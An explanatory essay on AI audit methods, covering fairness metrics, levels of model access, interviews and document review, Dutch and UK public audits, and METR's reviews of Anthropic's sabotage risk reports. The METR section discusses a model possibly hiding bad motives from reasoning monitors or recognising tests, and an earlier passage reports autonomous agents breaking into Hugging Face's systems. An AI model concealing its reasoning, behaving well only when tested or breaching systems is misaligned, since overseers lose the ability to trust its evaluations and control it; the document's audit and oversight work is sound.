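# Qualitative and Quantitative Methods in AI Audits, and the Data and Model Access They Need

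## What an AI audit is and what its evidence consists of

In an AI audit, someone other than the people who built an AI system judges that system, or the organisation that operates it (the auditee), against stated criteria. The system may be anything from a program that sorts job applications to a large language model. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the auditee's own public promises. Some laws require audits, such as New York City's 2021 law on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Companies commission other audits voluntarily, and journalists and academics carry out many without any agreement with the company.

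Writers use the word "audit" loosely, partly because it comes from both financial accounting and the audit study, a type of field experiment. Government economists developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024). That paper's own definition of an audit is similar to the experiment: an empirical study, qualitative or quantitative, that compares what a system does with what people expect of it, as part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition closer to financial auditing, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It distinguishes verification,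 which confirms a specific claim (such as the amount of computing power a company used in training), from evaluation, which measures or analyses a property whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. The audits it proposes for the most advanced AI developers include both.

Older industries use the term "audit" more strictly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that an audit in aerospace needs independent outside auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur. A fault in the whole aircraft, for example, calls for a test of the whole aircraft. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks at least one of these requirements. The paper reviews 58 documents on auditing how the parts of AI systems fit together, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed or sketched a method rather than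 applying an existing one.

### Who audits

Internal auditors work for the auditee, but outside the team that built the system. Contracted auditors work for an outside firm that the auditee hires. Third-party auditors have no contract with the auditee; they may be regulators, reporters, academics or campaigning organisations. In much of the literature, internal audits are called "first-party" and contracted audits "second-party".

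The labels matter because companies like to claim the most independent one. The researchers Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, while working as its contractors. The company marketed the result as a third-party audit, although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Members of the research community objected in an open letter. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) presents the episode as a warning about contracted audits in general. Careful researchers also use the term "third-party" differently. Brundage and colleagues apply it even to an auditor paid by the auditee, whom the stricter definition would class as a contractor. They ask for safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods between industry and auditing jobs.

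External auditors tend to have less access than internal ones. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of third-party auditors reported lacking the data or technical access their work required, while no internal auditor did. Third-party auditors were freer to disclose their results. Half said they always did so, while some internal and contracted auditors could do so at most half the time, or never. The groups were very small (12 internal, 16 contracted and 11 third-party auditors), so only the direction of these differences deserves much trust.

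### From finding a harm to reporting it

A fictional company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a screener, a program that reads each application and either passes it on for interview or rejects it. Someone now wants to audit the screener.

Calculating how the screener treats different groups, the step most people picture, comes late in an audit. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into seven stages. An auditor has to learn that the screener exists and whom it might hurt (harms discovery), and decide what behaviour would be acceptable (setting standards). The auditor then gets evidence through channels the company provides (transparency infrastructure) or by gathering it independently (data collection). The calculations come next (performance analysis). Afterwards the auditor reports the findings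 (communication), and someone presses the company to act on them (advocacy).

Mistakes made early in an audit carry through to the end. If auditors don't talk to people returning from parental leave at the discovery stage, they won't think to compute a rejection rate for applicants with a gap in their employment history. Even careful statistics on sex and race won't show whether the system unfairly rejects these applicants.

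### What the numbers settle and what they leave open

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and the screener passes 500 from A and 400 from B. Auditors commonly report three figures.

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision: 500 / 1,000 = 50% for group A and 400 / 1,000 = 40% for group B.
- The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate: 40 / 50 = 0.8 for group B.
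- The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two selection rates: 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points.

Two screeners can have the same impact ratio but different gaps. A stricter screener that passed 5% of group A and 4% of group B would still have an impact ratio of 0.8, but its gap would be one percentage point. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write the gap more generally as |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's output for an applicant x, A marks the applicant's group, and E is the average. If the output is 1 for "pass" and 0 for "reject", each average is a selection rate. If the output is a score between 0 and 1, the formula compares average scores, which may differ even when the two groups have equal selection rates.

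These figures leave much unknown, though more quantitative data can resolve some of it. A ten-point gap would be a difference of only one person if each group had ten applicants, but chance alone would rarely produce it if each had a thousand. The applicants in the two groups may also have differed in experience, and an auditor with fuller records can compare those with similar experience. Whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well is also a quantitative question, but the data are hard to get because nobody hired them.

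Auditors have to answer other questions from minutes, emails, contracts and people's memories, because selection rates have no bearing on them. These questions include who approved the screener and what they had seen when they did, whether an engineer noticed the gap and raised it, and why the company decided that past hires were the right model for future ones. Auditors may also ask whether recruiters ever overrule a rejection and whether an applicant can appeal.

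Quantitative evidence consists of counts and measurements that the auditor analyses statistically, such as selection rates, error rates and test scores. Qualitative evidence consists of words, records and observations that the auditor interprets, such as interviews, documents and transcripts. The distinction depends on how the auditor analyses the material as well as on the material itself. For example, an auditor who interviews forty rejected applicants and counts how many mention a career break has produced quantitative evidence from interviews. Quantitative work also requires judgement. Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, pointed out to Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot satisfy every statistical definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to decide which one suits the case, and that decision is ethical and qualitative.

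### Forms of access

An auditor's access to a system is separate from the kind of evidence the auditor produces with that access. The usual vocabulary for access comes from software testing, and a few machine-learning terms help explain it. A neural network's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while handling a particular input. Its gradients show how the result would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples.

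| Form of access | What the auditor gets | In the case of the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Submits invented applications and notes which ones pass |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations | Also sees how close each application came to passing |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, usually with the ability to modify a copy | Looks for the part of the network that reacts to an applicant's postcode, and alters it to see what changes |
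| Outside-the-box | Information other than the model itself: documentation, code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Reads the vendor's test reports and inspects the past hiring decisions used in training |
| Individual-level data | One record per person or decision, as opposed to totals or averages | Receives a row for each real applicant, with group, qualifications and outcome |

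The first four forms follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argues the claim in its title. Other authors treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. Individual-level data has its own row because a company can share many documents and still release only totals. In the screener example, the totals are enough to calculate the impact ratio, but they can't be used to compare applicants with the same qualifications.

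Authors disagree on where grey-box access begins and ends. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box access, and reserves the white-box label for fine-tuning in which the evaluator also rewrites the mathematical objective used in training. Its black-box category is also broad, and can include the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without safety training, and the option to turn off the filters on the model's inputs and outputs, none of which an ordinary customer gets.

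Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy its weights. They class it as grey-box access very close to white-box. For most tests it works as well as full white-box access.

Goyal and colleagues avoid drawing the line by using a numbered scale. Level 0 is the model's output, level 1 adds the raw scores behind it, and each further level opens one more layer of the network, working inward from the output. The scale suits experiments, where researchers want to add access one step at a time, but it covers only what an auditor can observe inside the model and leaves out documents and the right to retrain a copy. A colour label such as "black box" therefore gives little information about an audit on its own, and a list of what the auditor could do is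 more useful.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator has. An evaluator with a week may learn much less than one who has a month and the same permissions, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The kind of evidence an audit gathers does not always depend on how much access the auditors have, as two cases show. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved in the breach. The news organisation ProPublica had no contract with the company Northpointe when it examined Northpointe's program for scoring how likely defendants are to reoffend, but it still found statistical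 evidence that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

Auditors with the same relationship to the auditee can also use different methods. The pymetrics contractors tested the software on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA, hired by another candidate-screening firm, HireVue, reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company.

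Even deep access does not guarantee that auditors will obtain adequate evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) notes that, under assurance standards, auditors should tie each conclusion to sufficient and appropriate evidence. Even a terabyte of activations may not meet either criterion.

### A toolbox full of measuring instruments

In practice, auditors have favoured quantitative methods. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wrote to contacts at 189 organisations and received 152 replies, 90 of them from the United States. Only 56 respondents had personally worked on an audit. Among the auditors who described their practice, 77% said they assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, while 51% said they examined the corporate environment and engineering process. The four most common methods were all quantitative, and each was used by more than 70% of auditors.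 The four least common, which included checking whistleblower protection and team diversity, were each used by fewer than 40%. Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify all four of these as "structural or qualitative", although one of them, testing robustness against hostile use, often produces numbers.

Respondents did not defend this balance, and between 77% and 80% thought a good audit needed both qualitative risk assessment and technical review, though these figures include the many respondents who had never done an audit. The survey dates from 2022, so it is best read as a record of the field's early years.

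Ojewale and colleagues then counted audit tools, which they defined broadly as any software, service, framework or other artefact that people use to conduct audits. In August 2022 they listed 148 from academic audits, news articles, government reports and existing catalogues. By October they had found 181 more through keyword searches on Google and GitHub and references in what they had already collected. They added another 61 by September 2023, for a total of 390. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations.

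Only two of the tools for performance analysis were for qualitative analysis, which is under 2% whether the total is 116, as in the paper's text, or 126, as in its table. The rest measured accuracy or safety (63), explained a model's behaviour (33) or assessed fairness (27). These subtotals add up to more than 116, and the totals for the seven stages add up to more than 390, so some tools evidently have more than one label.

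More than two qualitative tools existed. The largest group in the collection, 184 tools for setting standards, consists mostly of statements of principle, checklists and documentation templates, and only 8% of the tools in that group contain code or data. The data-collection group includes aids for interviews and surveys. Auditors lacked help with *analysing* qualitative material about how a system performs. A count of tools also understates how common interviewing is, because an interviewer needs a list of questions and a recorder more than a dedicated tool.

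Still, the practitioners Ojewale and colleagues spoke to rarely mentioned qualitative tools, and some complained that the tools they had were too narrow. One civil society auditor wanted guidance on the parts of an audit that are not about fairness. Others doubted the validity of the popular quantitative methods.

The collected tools are mainly in English and from Western organisations. Ojewale and colleagues tried some translated searches, including on the Chinese search engine Baidu, and found no more tools, but they think there are probably others that their method could not find. The interviews were also concentrated in the West, with 22 in North America and five in Europe, and the researchers began recruiting through their own professional contacts.

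Newer counts sort tools by other criteria, so they cannot directly update the figure of two. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 226 tools for responsible AI and found that only 82 came with any evidence from their creators that they were usable or effective. Of those 82, 78% addressed the work of developers, 18% the work of an organisation's leaders and 10% the people a system affects. The review searched Ojewale and colleagues' collection among other lists, so it is not independent of the earlier review, and it also covers only English. Davis and colleagues cite another 2025 count, in which 57% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and 3% at the full system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also describes the available tools, metrics and standards as inadequate for rigorous audits.

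The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) maintains the most current list, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Of twenty entries dated between 12 October and 12 November 2026, thirteen were technical and seven procedural. One technical entry helps beginners do the screener calculation. The user uploads a spreadsheet, picks a sensitive attribute and an outcome, and receives each group's approval rate and the demographic parity gap. A typical procedural entry is a 13-point data protection checklist for companies in Qatar. These proportions may overstate the share of technical tools, because the OECD gathers popular software projects from GitHub automatically, while someone has to submit a checklist by hand.

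## Interviews, document review and site visits

To find out why the screener passes fewer applicants from group B, an auditor has to reconstruct how the company chose, built and used it. Most of that history is in the company's files and its employees' memories, and auditors had methods for collecting evidence from both long before AI. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) adapts the procedure for auditing ordinary information systems, which has planning, fieldwork and reporting phases.

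### Planning

An auditor starts by writing down criteria that the company can clearly meet or miss. "Before launch, someone compared selection rates by sex and ethnicity, and a named manager approved the result" is usable because the auditor can check whether both steps happened. "The company uses AI fairly" is too vague.

Benbouzid and colleagues argue that the auditor and the audited organisation should both know in advance which standards apply, which documents the auditor will collect and which roles the auditor will ask about. They plan the audit around four steps in the system's life: formalising the problem, managing the data, managing the model and deploying it. Starting from a European Commission checklist on trustworthy AI, the auditor notes for each step which documents ought to exist, who is responsible for them and what could go wrong.

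Next, the auditor requests records. A company may answer a general request with little more than its policies, so the auditor asks for specific items and for an index of the project's files, which shows what else exists. The records then help the auditor choose interviewees, since the people named on a launch approval or in a bug tracker may not be the ones management would suggest. For each decision, the auditor needs to interview someone who took part in it, and the interviewees should include junior and former employees as well as managers.

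| Question about the screener | Records | People | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the company train it on past hires? | Project proposal, design notes, vendor contract | Product manager, head of recruitment | Emails from the weeks of the decision |
| Did anyone see the gap before launch? | Test reports, bug tracker, launch approval | Engineer who ran the tests, manager who approved the launch | Creation dates of the test files |
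| Does it penalise career breaks? | List of input fields, data preparation code | Data engineer | Settings of the live system |
| Do recruiters overrule rejections? | Training manual, log of overruled decisions | Recruiters from several offices | A random sample of rejected applications |
| Can applicants appeal? | Complaints procedure and case files | Complaints staff | Interviews with rejected applicants |

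### Fieldwork and findings

In a semi-structured interview, the auditor asks everyone the same core questions and follows up freely on the answers. The core questions make the interviews comparable, and the follow-ups bring out matters the auditor didn't know to ask about. Open questions work best at the start. "How did the screener come to go live?" lets an engineer mention a missed deadline, whereas "Did you test for bias?" makes it easy to just say yes. The auditor also asks how people know what they describe, because someone who attended a meeting is a more reliable source on it than someone who heard about it later.

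In a walkthrough, an employee performs a task while the auditor watches, ideally at the employee's usual desk and with the usual software. Suppose the screener's manual requires recruiters to read every application that fell just short of the pass mark. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to find the folder with those applications, the auditor has reason to doubt that anyone reads them and can check the folder's access log.

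The auditor then codes the material, which means labelling each passage of an interview or document by subject, such as "knew of the gap before launch" or "pressure to meet the deadline". Some labels come from the criteria and others from the material itself. Two people often code the same passages separately and compare the results. Putting all the passages on one subject side by side makes contradictions easier to see.

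Auditors should check important statements against a second source, a practice called triangulation. If an engineer remembers reporting a problem in March and the manager doesn't, a dated entry in the bug tracker can settle the question. The sources have to be independent. Two managers who prepared for their interviews from the same briefing note count as one source, and so do an interview and a memo that summarises it.

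Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish information that the auditee discloses from evidence that auditors use their access to produce themselves, for example by querying a database. Auditors have to trust that disclosed information is correct unless they have the access to check it. An auditor who has read that recruiters overrule 5% of rejections can check that figure with access to the log, by counting the overruled decisions.

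Each finding should cite its evidence. A finding about the screener might state that company policy requires a comparison of selection rates before launch, that the manager approved the launch on 2 April, and that the engineer created the comparison file on 9 April. It would then give the reason for the early approval that the interviews and emails support, such as a promise to a client. A reader who doubts the finding can ask to see that evidence. The evidence does not show how much of the ten-point gap the late comparison caused. An earlier comparison might have led the company to retrain the screener, or the manager might have approved the launch anyway.

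Benbouzid and colleagues tested their procedure in two pilots on real systems from two organisations. Both organisations were willing participants and members of etami, a consortium on trustworthy AI, so the pilots are a poor guide to how the procedure would work at a reluctant company.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed an influential earlier framework for internal auditors in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It has five stages for auditing a system before its release. Auditors set the scope and the ethical principles to apply, map the people involved and interview them, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on what to fix and whether to launch. Benbouzid and colleagues call this a major contribution, but they note that the organisation defines its own principles, and they doubt that such an audit can discover whether a system is really ethical. For example, if the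 company's only principle is that the screener should agree with its past recruiters, a screener that has learned those recruiters' prejudices will pass.

### Audits by public bodies

Public auditors can set the audit criteria themselves. The Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit drew one up in consultation with many government organisations and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the Court also tested whether this framework was useful in practice.

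*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), covers nine algorithms from nine organisations. The auditors looked for systems in current use with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and they deliberately mixed simple and complex ones. The full Dutch report groups the findings under governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

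According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), a news release on the audit, three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements: one decides whether drivers are medically fit, one matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one checks benefit payments. The other six had various faults. Two organisations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

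Most of these findings concern missing controls, which records and interviews are well suited to identify. For example, the police did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. This is a serious omission, but it does not show whether the forecasts were biased. Someone would have to do that check to find out.

The junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court found the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

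The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has continued these audits. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a ministerial letter to the Dutch parliament, the Court was examining three algorithms in that year's audit of government accounts, as it had in previous years. In a later budget letter, the Court recalled having raised the protection of algorithms both in 2022 and in a 2024 study of border checks based on passenger data. It also devoted a section of its report on the Justice Ministry's 2025 accounts to iTrechter, another police algorithm.

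In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported on its audits of companies that develop or provide recruitment software. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names instead of asking. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. To confirm that the companies had acted on them, a later auditor would need to see the changed settings and evidence that records had been deleted.

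### Reviewing a company's written argument

Benbouzid and colleagues recommend, as one option, that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough to use. An auditor can then challenge its assumptions and evidence one by one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this with a series of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

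In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own, against their developer's wishes, in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence on whether Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic employees also answered METR's questions in writing and on calls.

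METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several were about the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have been unlikely to find this error by reading the report alone.

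METR agreed that the risk was low. Its final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. The main disagreement was about concealment. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might be a simple task that needed no written reasoning. The model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, which would make its good behaviour during tests weaker evidence.

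The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was published in March and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again read an unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Some answers removed objections, but in others Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in one experiment, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the rest. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It also acknowledged that it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

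METR's other main objection concerned a staff survey, Anthropic's primary evidence on the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR pointed out that five had first answered differently, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it already possible. Anthropic had then contacted those five, and METR understood that all had changed their answers.

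Also in March, METR received the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, for a review of a separate Anthropic report that relied on the same survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, corrects the count. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing. The questionnaire itself had further faults:

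- The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so a negative answer could mean anything from 0% to just under 50%.
- A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards that answer.
- Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think the conversations put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries.

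METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. In a summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Reviewing an argument can therefore show that the reasons for a claim are weak, but reviewers may need other evidence to determine whether the claim is true.

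METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

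### What these methods require

The auditor often needs little or no access to the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a small number of tests during ten working days of access to the model.

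These methods take a good deal of the auditee's time. The Opus 4 review ran from 20 August to 28 October 2025, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. For Opus 4.6, METR delivered a first draft in two weeks, but some of its questions took several rounds of messages. A hiring company would likewise have to release engineers and recruiters for interviews and have someone search old files.

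The auditor also needs confidential records, and companies want conditions in return. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and for the reviews of March and May 2026 Anthropic could redact the text and veto publication. Anthropic made little use of these powers. METR rephrased one minor point in March, and Anthropic redacted nothing in May. But an auditor who knows that the company can block publication has a reason to soften the findings. METR has said it wants to limit the company's power over such reviews to redactions.

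The auditor needs to choose the interviewees and speak to them without a manager present. Employees who speak frankly need protection from retaliation. Leaving out names may not be enough if only one engineer ran the tests, so the auditor may have to find a supporting document and cite that instead of the interview.

### How the method can go wrong

Much of the evidence depends on the auditee's word. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. An auditee's answers can also mislead without being lies. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used. The Court found that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk and had not assessed the risks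 of more than half of them. An auditor who relied on the government's public register would have missed most of the systems, because it listed only 5% of them.

Triangulation is the standard remedy, and METR attempted it with the Opus 4 checklist. It asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time of publication it had managed to interview only one. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, which is mildly reassuring but confirms only the facts that employee knew.

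The company also influenced who came forward. Anthropic had posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and people with a grievance may be either keener than others to volunteer or more afraid to. METR was also allowed to contact other employees privately, which is the better arrangement. An auditor of the screener could choose interviewees from a full staff list, some for their roles and others at random, and keep their names from management. Auditors can also ask who has complained. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the risk report, and Anthropic stated that it had received no reports of relevant violations. This could mean that employees had nothing to report or that they did not feel safe reporting violations.

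Written procedures can differ from what people do. Walkthroughs help, but employees tend to follow the rules more closely while an auditor is watching. Records from ordinary days are harder to stage, if the auditor, not the company, picks them. Suppose the manual requires a recruiter to read each borderline rejection, and recruiters skip a share p of them. The chance that a random sample of n of these files contains at least one skipped case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if there are many more than n files in total. With p = 10% and n = 30, that is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If recruiters skip only 2%, a sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of including a skipped case, and the auditor needs about 150 files to reach 95%. The auditor can detect a skipped reading only if it leaves a trace, such as a missing entry in the log.

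Another auditor might read the same material and reach a different verdict, because whether a weakness counts as "minor" or "significant" is a matter of judgement. Benbouzid and colleagues also accept that results are harder to compare across audits when auditors devise their own tests for a system. Published criteria, such as those in the Dutch framework, reduce disagreement. METR defines each level of severity in its reviews and quotes the passages it disputes, so a reader can disagree with a particular rating. Giving a second team the same files and comparing the two sets of findings would be a stricter check. Anthropic partly does this by publishing an internal review beside METR's, although the internal reviewers work for the company being audited.

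Confidentiality limits all such checks by outsiders. Alongside its November 2026 review, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had deeper access to the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

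## Evidence collected without the company's cooperation

METR could question Anthropic's employees because Anthropic allowed it. If the company behind the screener refuses to answer, an auditor can still talk to rejected applicants, look for public records about the software, and observe how it handles applications. This evidence usually concerns how a system behaves and whom it affects, and rarely explains why the company built it that way.

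Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, described five designs for auditing internet platforms:

- **Code audit:** the researcher obtains the algorithm and reads it.
- **Noninvasive user audit:** the researcher asks users about their normal use of the platform, or collects records of it from them.
- **Scraping audit:** a program sends a site many requests and saves the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix.
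- **Sock puppet audit:** programs pose as users, typically through false accounts, and record what the platform shows them.
- **Crowdsourced audit:** people, either paid or volunteering, follow the researcher's instructions on the platform.

Sandvig and colleagues expected little from code audits, because companies guard their algorithms and because an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it receives. Even when part of Reddit's ranking code was published, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, largely because a paid person using a website seemed less likely to break US law than a program doing the same thing. They doubted that sock puppets would often be workable, but researchers have since used them widely. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, cites one audit that ran 120 sock-puppet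 accounts on X during the 2024 US election.

Outsiders can also use legal rights to information. People in the UK and the EU can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request records from public bodies, but seldom reach private companies directly. An outsider could request the screener's contract and test reports if a city council used it, but not if a supermarket did. Ojewale and colleagues count MuckRock, which helps people file such requests, as an audit tool. Reporters at the nonprofit Lighthouse Reports used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the model with which Rotterdam had selected welfare recipients for fraud investigations.

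| Method | What it yields | Who or what tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with affected people | Detailed accounts of what happened and what it cost them | People the auditor's contacts don't reach, and people who never learned that a program had judged them |
| User reports | Short descriptions of harm from many people | Users who came to no harm, or who didn't report it |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Contracts, manuals, correspondence, sometimes code | Systems with no public customer, and records the agency withholds |
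| Scraping | Copies of what a site publishes | Pages behind a login or tailored to one user |
| Automated accounts | What the system shows a user whose behaviour the auditor controls | The varied habits and long histories of real users |
| Paid or volunteer testers | The same, with real people at the keyboard | People who don't sign up for such work |
| Donated data | Records of what real users received | People who are unwilling to share their data or unaware of the project |

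### Testimony and user reports

For *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 American gig workers between 2021 and 2023. They worked for seven companies that assign rides and deliveries through apps, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex. The researchers found many of them through two workers' associations, and others through online flyers and personal referrals. The interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two hours.

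In the interviews, workers described their experience of algorithmic management. A Houston driver reported earning $20 in some hours and $2 in others, and staying out until four or five in the morning to make up the difference. Workers whose accounts the companies had closed generally had to appeal through the app or to call-centre staff who had little authority to reverse the decision.

To supplement the interviews, Human Rights Watch surveyed workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Of the 476 people who answered at least one question, 127 remained after the researchers removed outliers and ineligible, unreliable or fraudulent responses. After deductions for expenses and for the value of benefits that employees would receive, their median pay was $5.12 an hour, almost 30% below the federal minimum wage. Forty said a company had deactivated their account at least once, and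 nearly half of those said the company had later cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch could not verify these answers. It had asked the seven companies for data on pay and on the number of workers in Texas, but none supplied any.

Human Rights Watch regards the cleared cases as a sign of a high error rate, but it states that the survey does not represent all Texas workers. If a share p of all workers has been deactivated, and those workers are r times as likely as others to take part, they will make up rp / (rp + 1 − p) of the participants. In the survey, 40 of 127 workers, or 31%, had been deactivated. If deactivated workers were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be about 13%. But recruiters also looked for participants at airports and restaurants, where a deactivated driver has no reason to wait. If deactivated workers were half as likely to respond, the true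 share would be about 48%. An outsider has no way to determine r, so the testimony is good evidence that wrongful deactivations happen and of what they do to people, but weak evidence of how often they happen.

User reports have the same weakness to a greater degree, because people submit them specifically to report harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each report. The raters found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot reportedly validated the beliefs. Four of the 185 reports, all from relatives or others close to the person, described a death by suicide.

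Who submits a report also affects what it contains. Loss of insight, meaning people no longer recognise their beliefs as a symptom, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the 90 second-hand reports than in the 95 first-hand ones. Morrin and colleagues point out that people who lack insight may be unable to report it, though relatives may also be more likely to write about severe cases. The raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present, because many accounts were brief. The researchers present their results as an early warning that justifies further study, and do not estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it.

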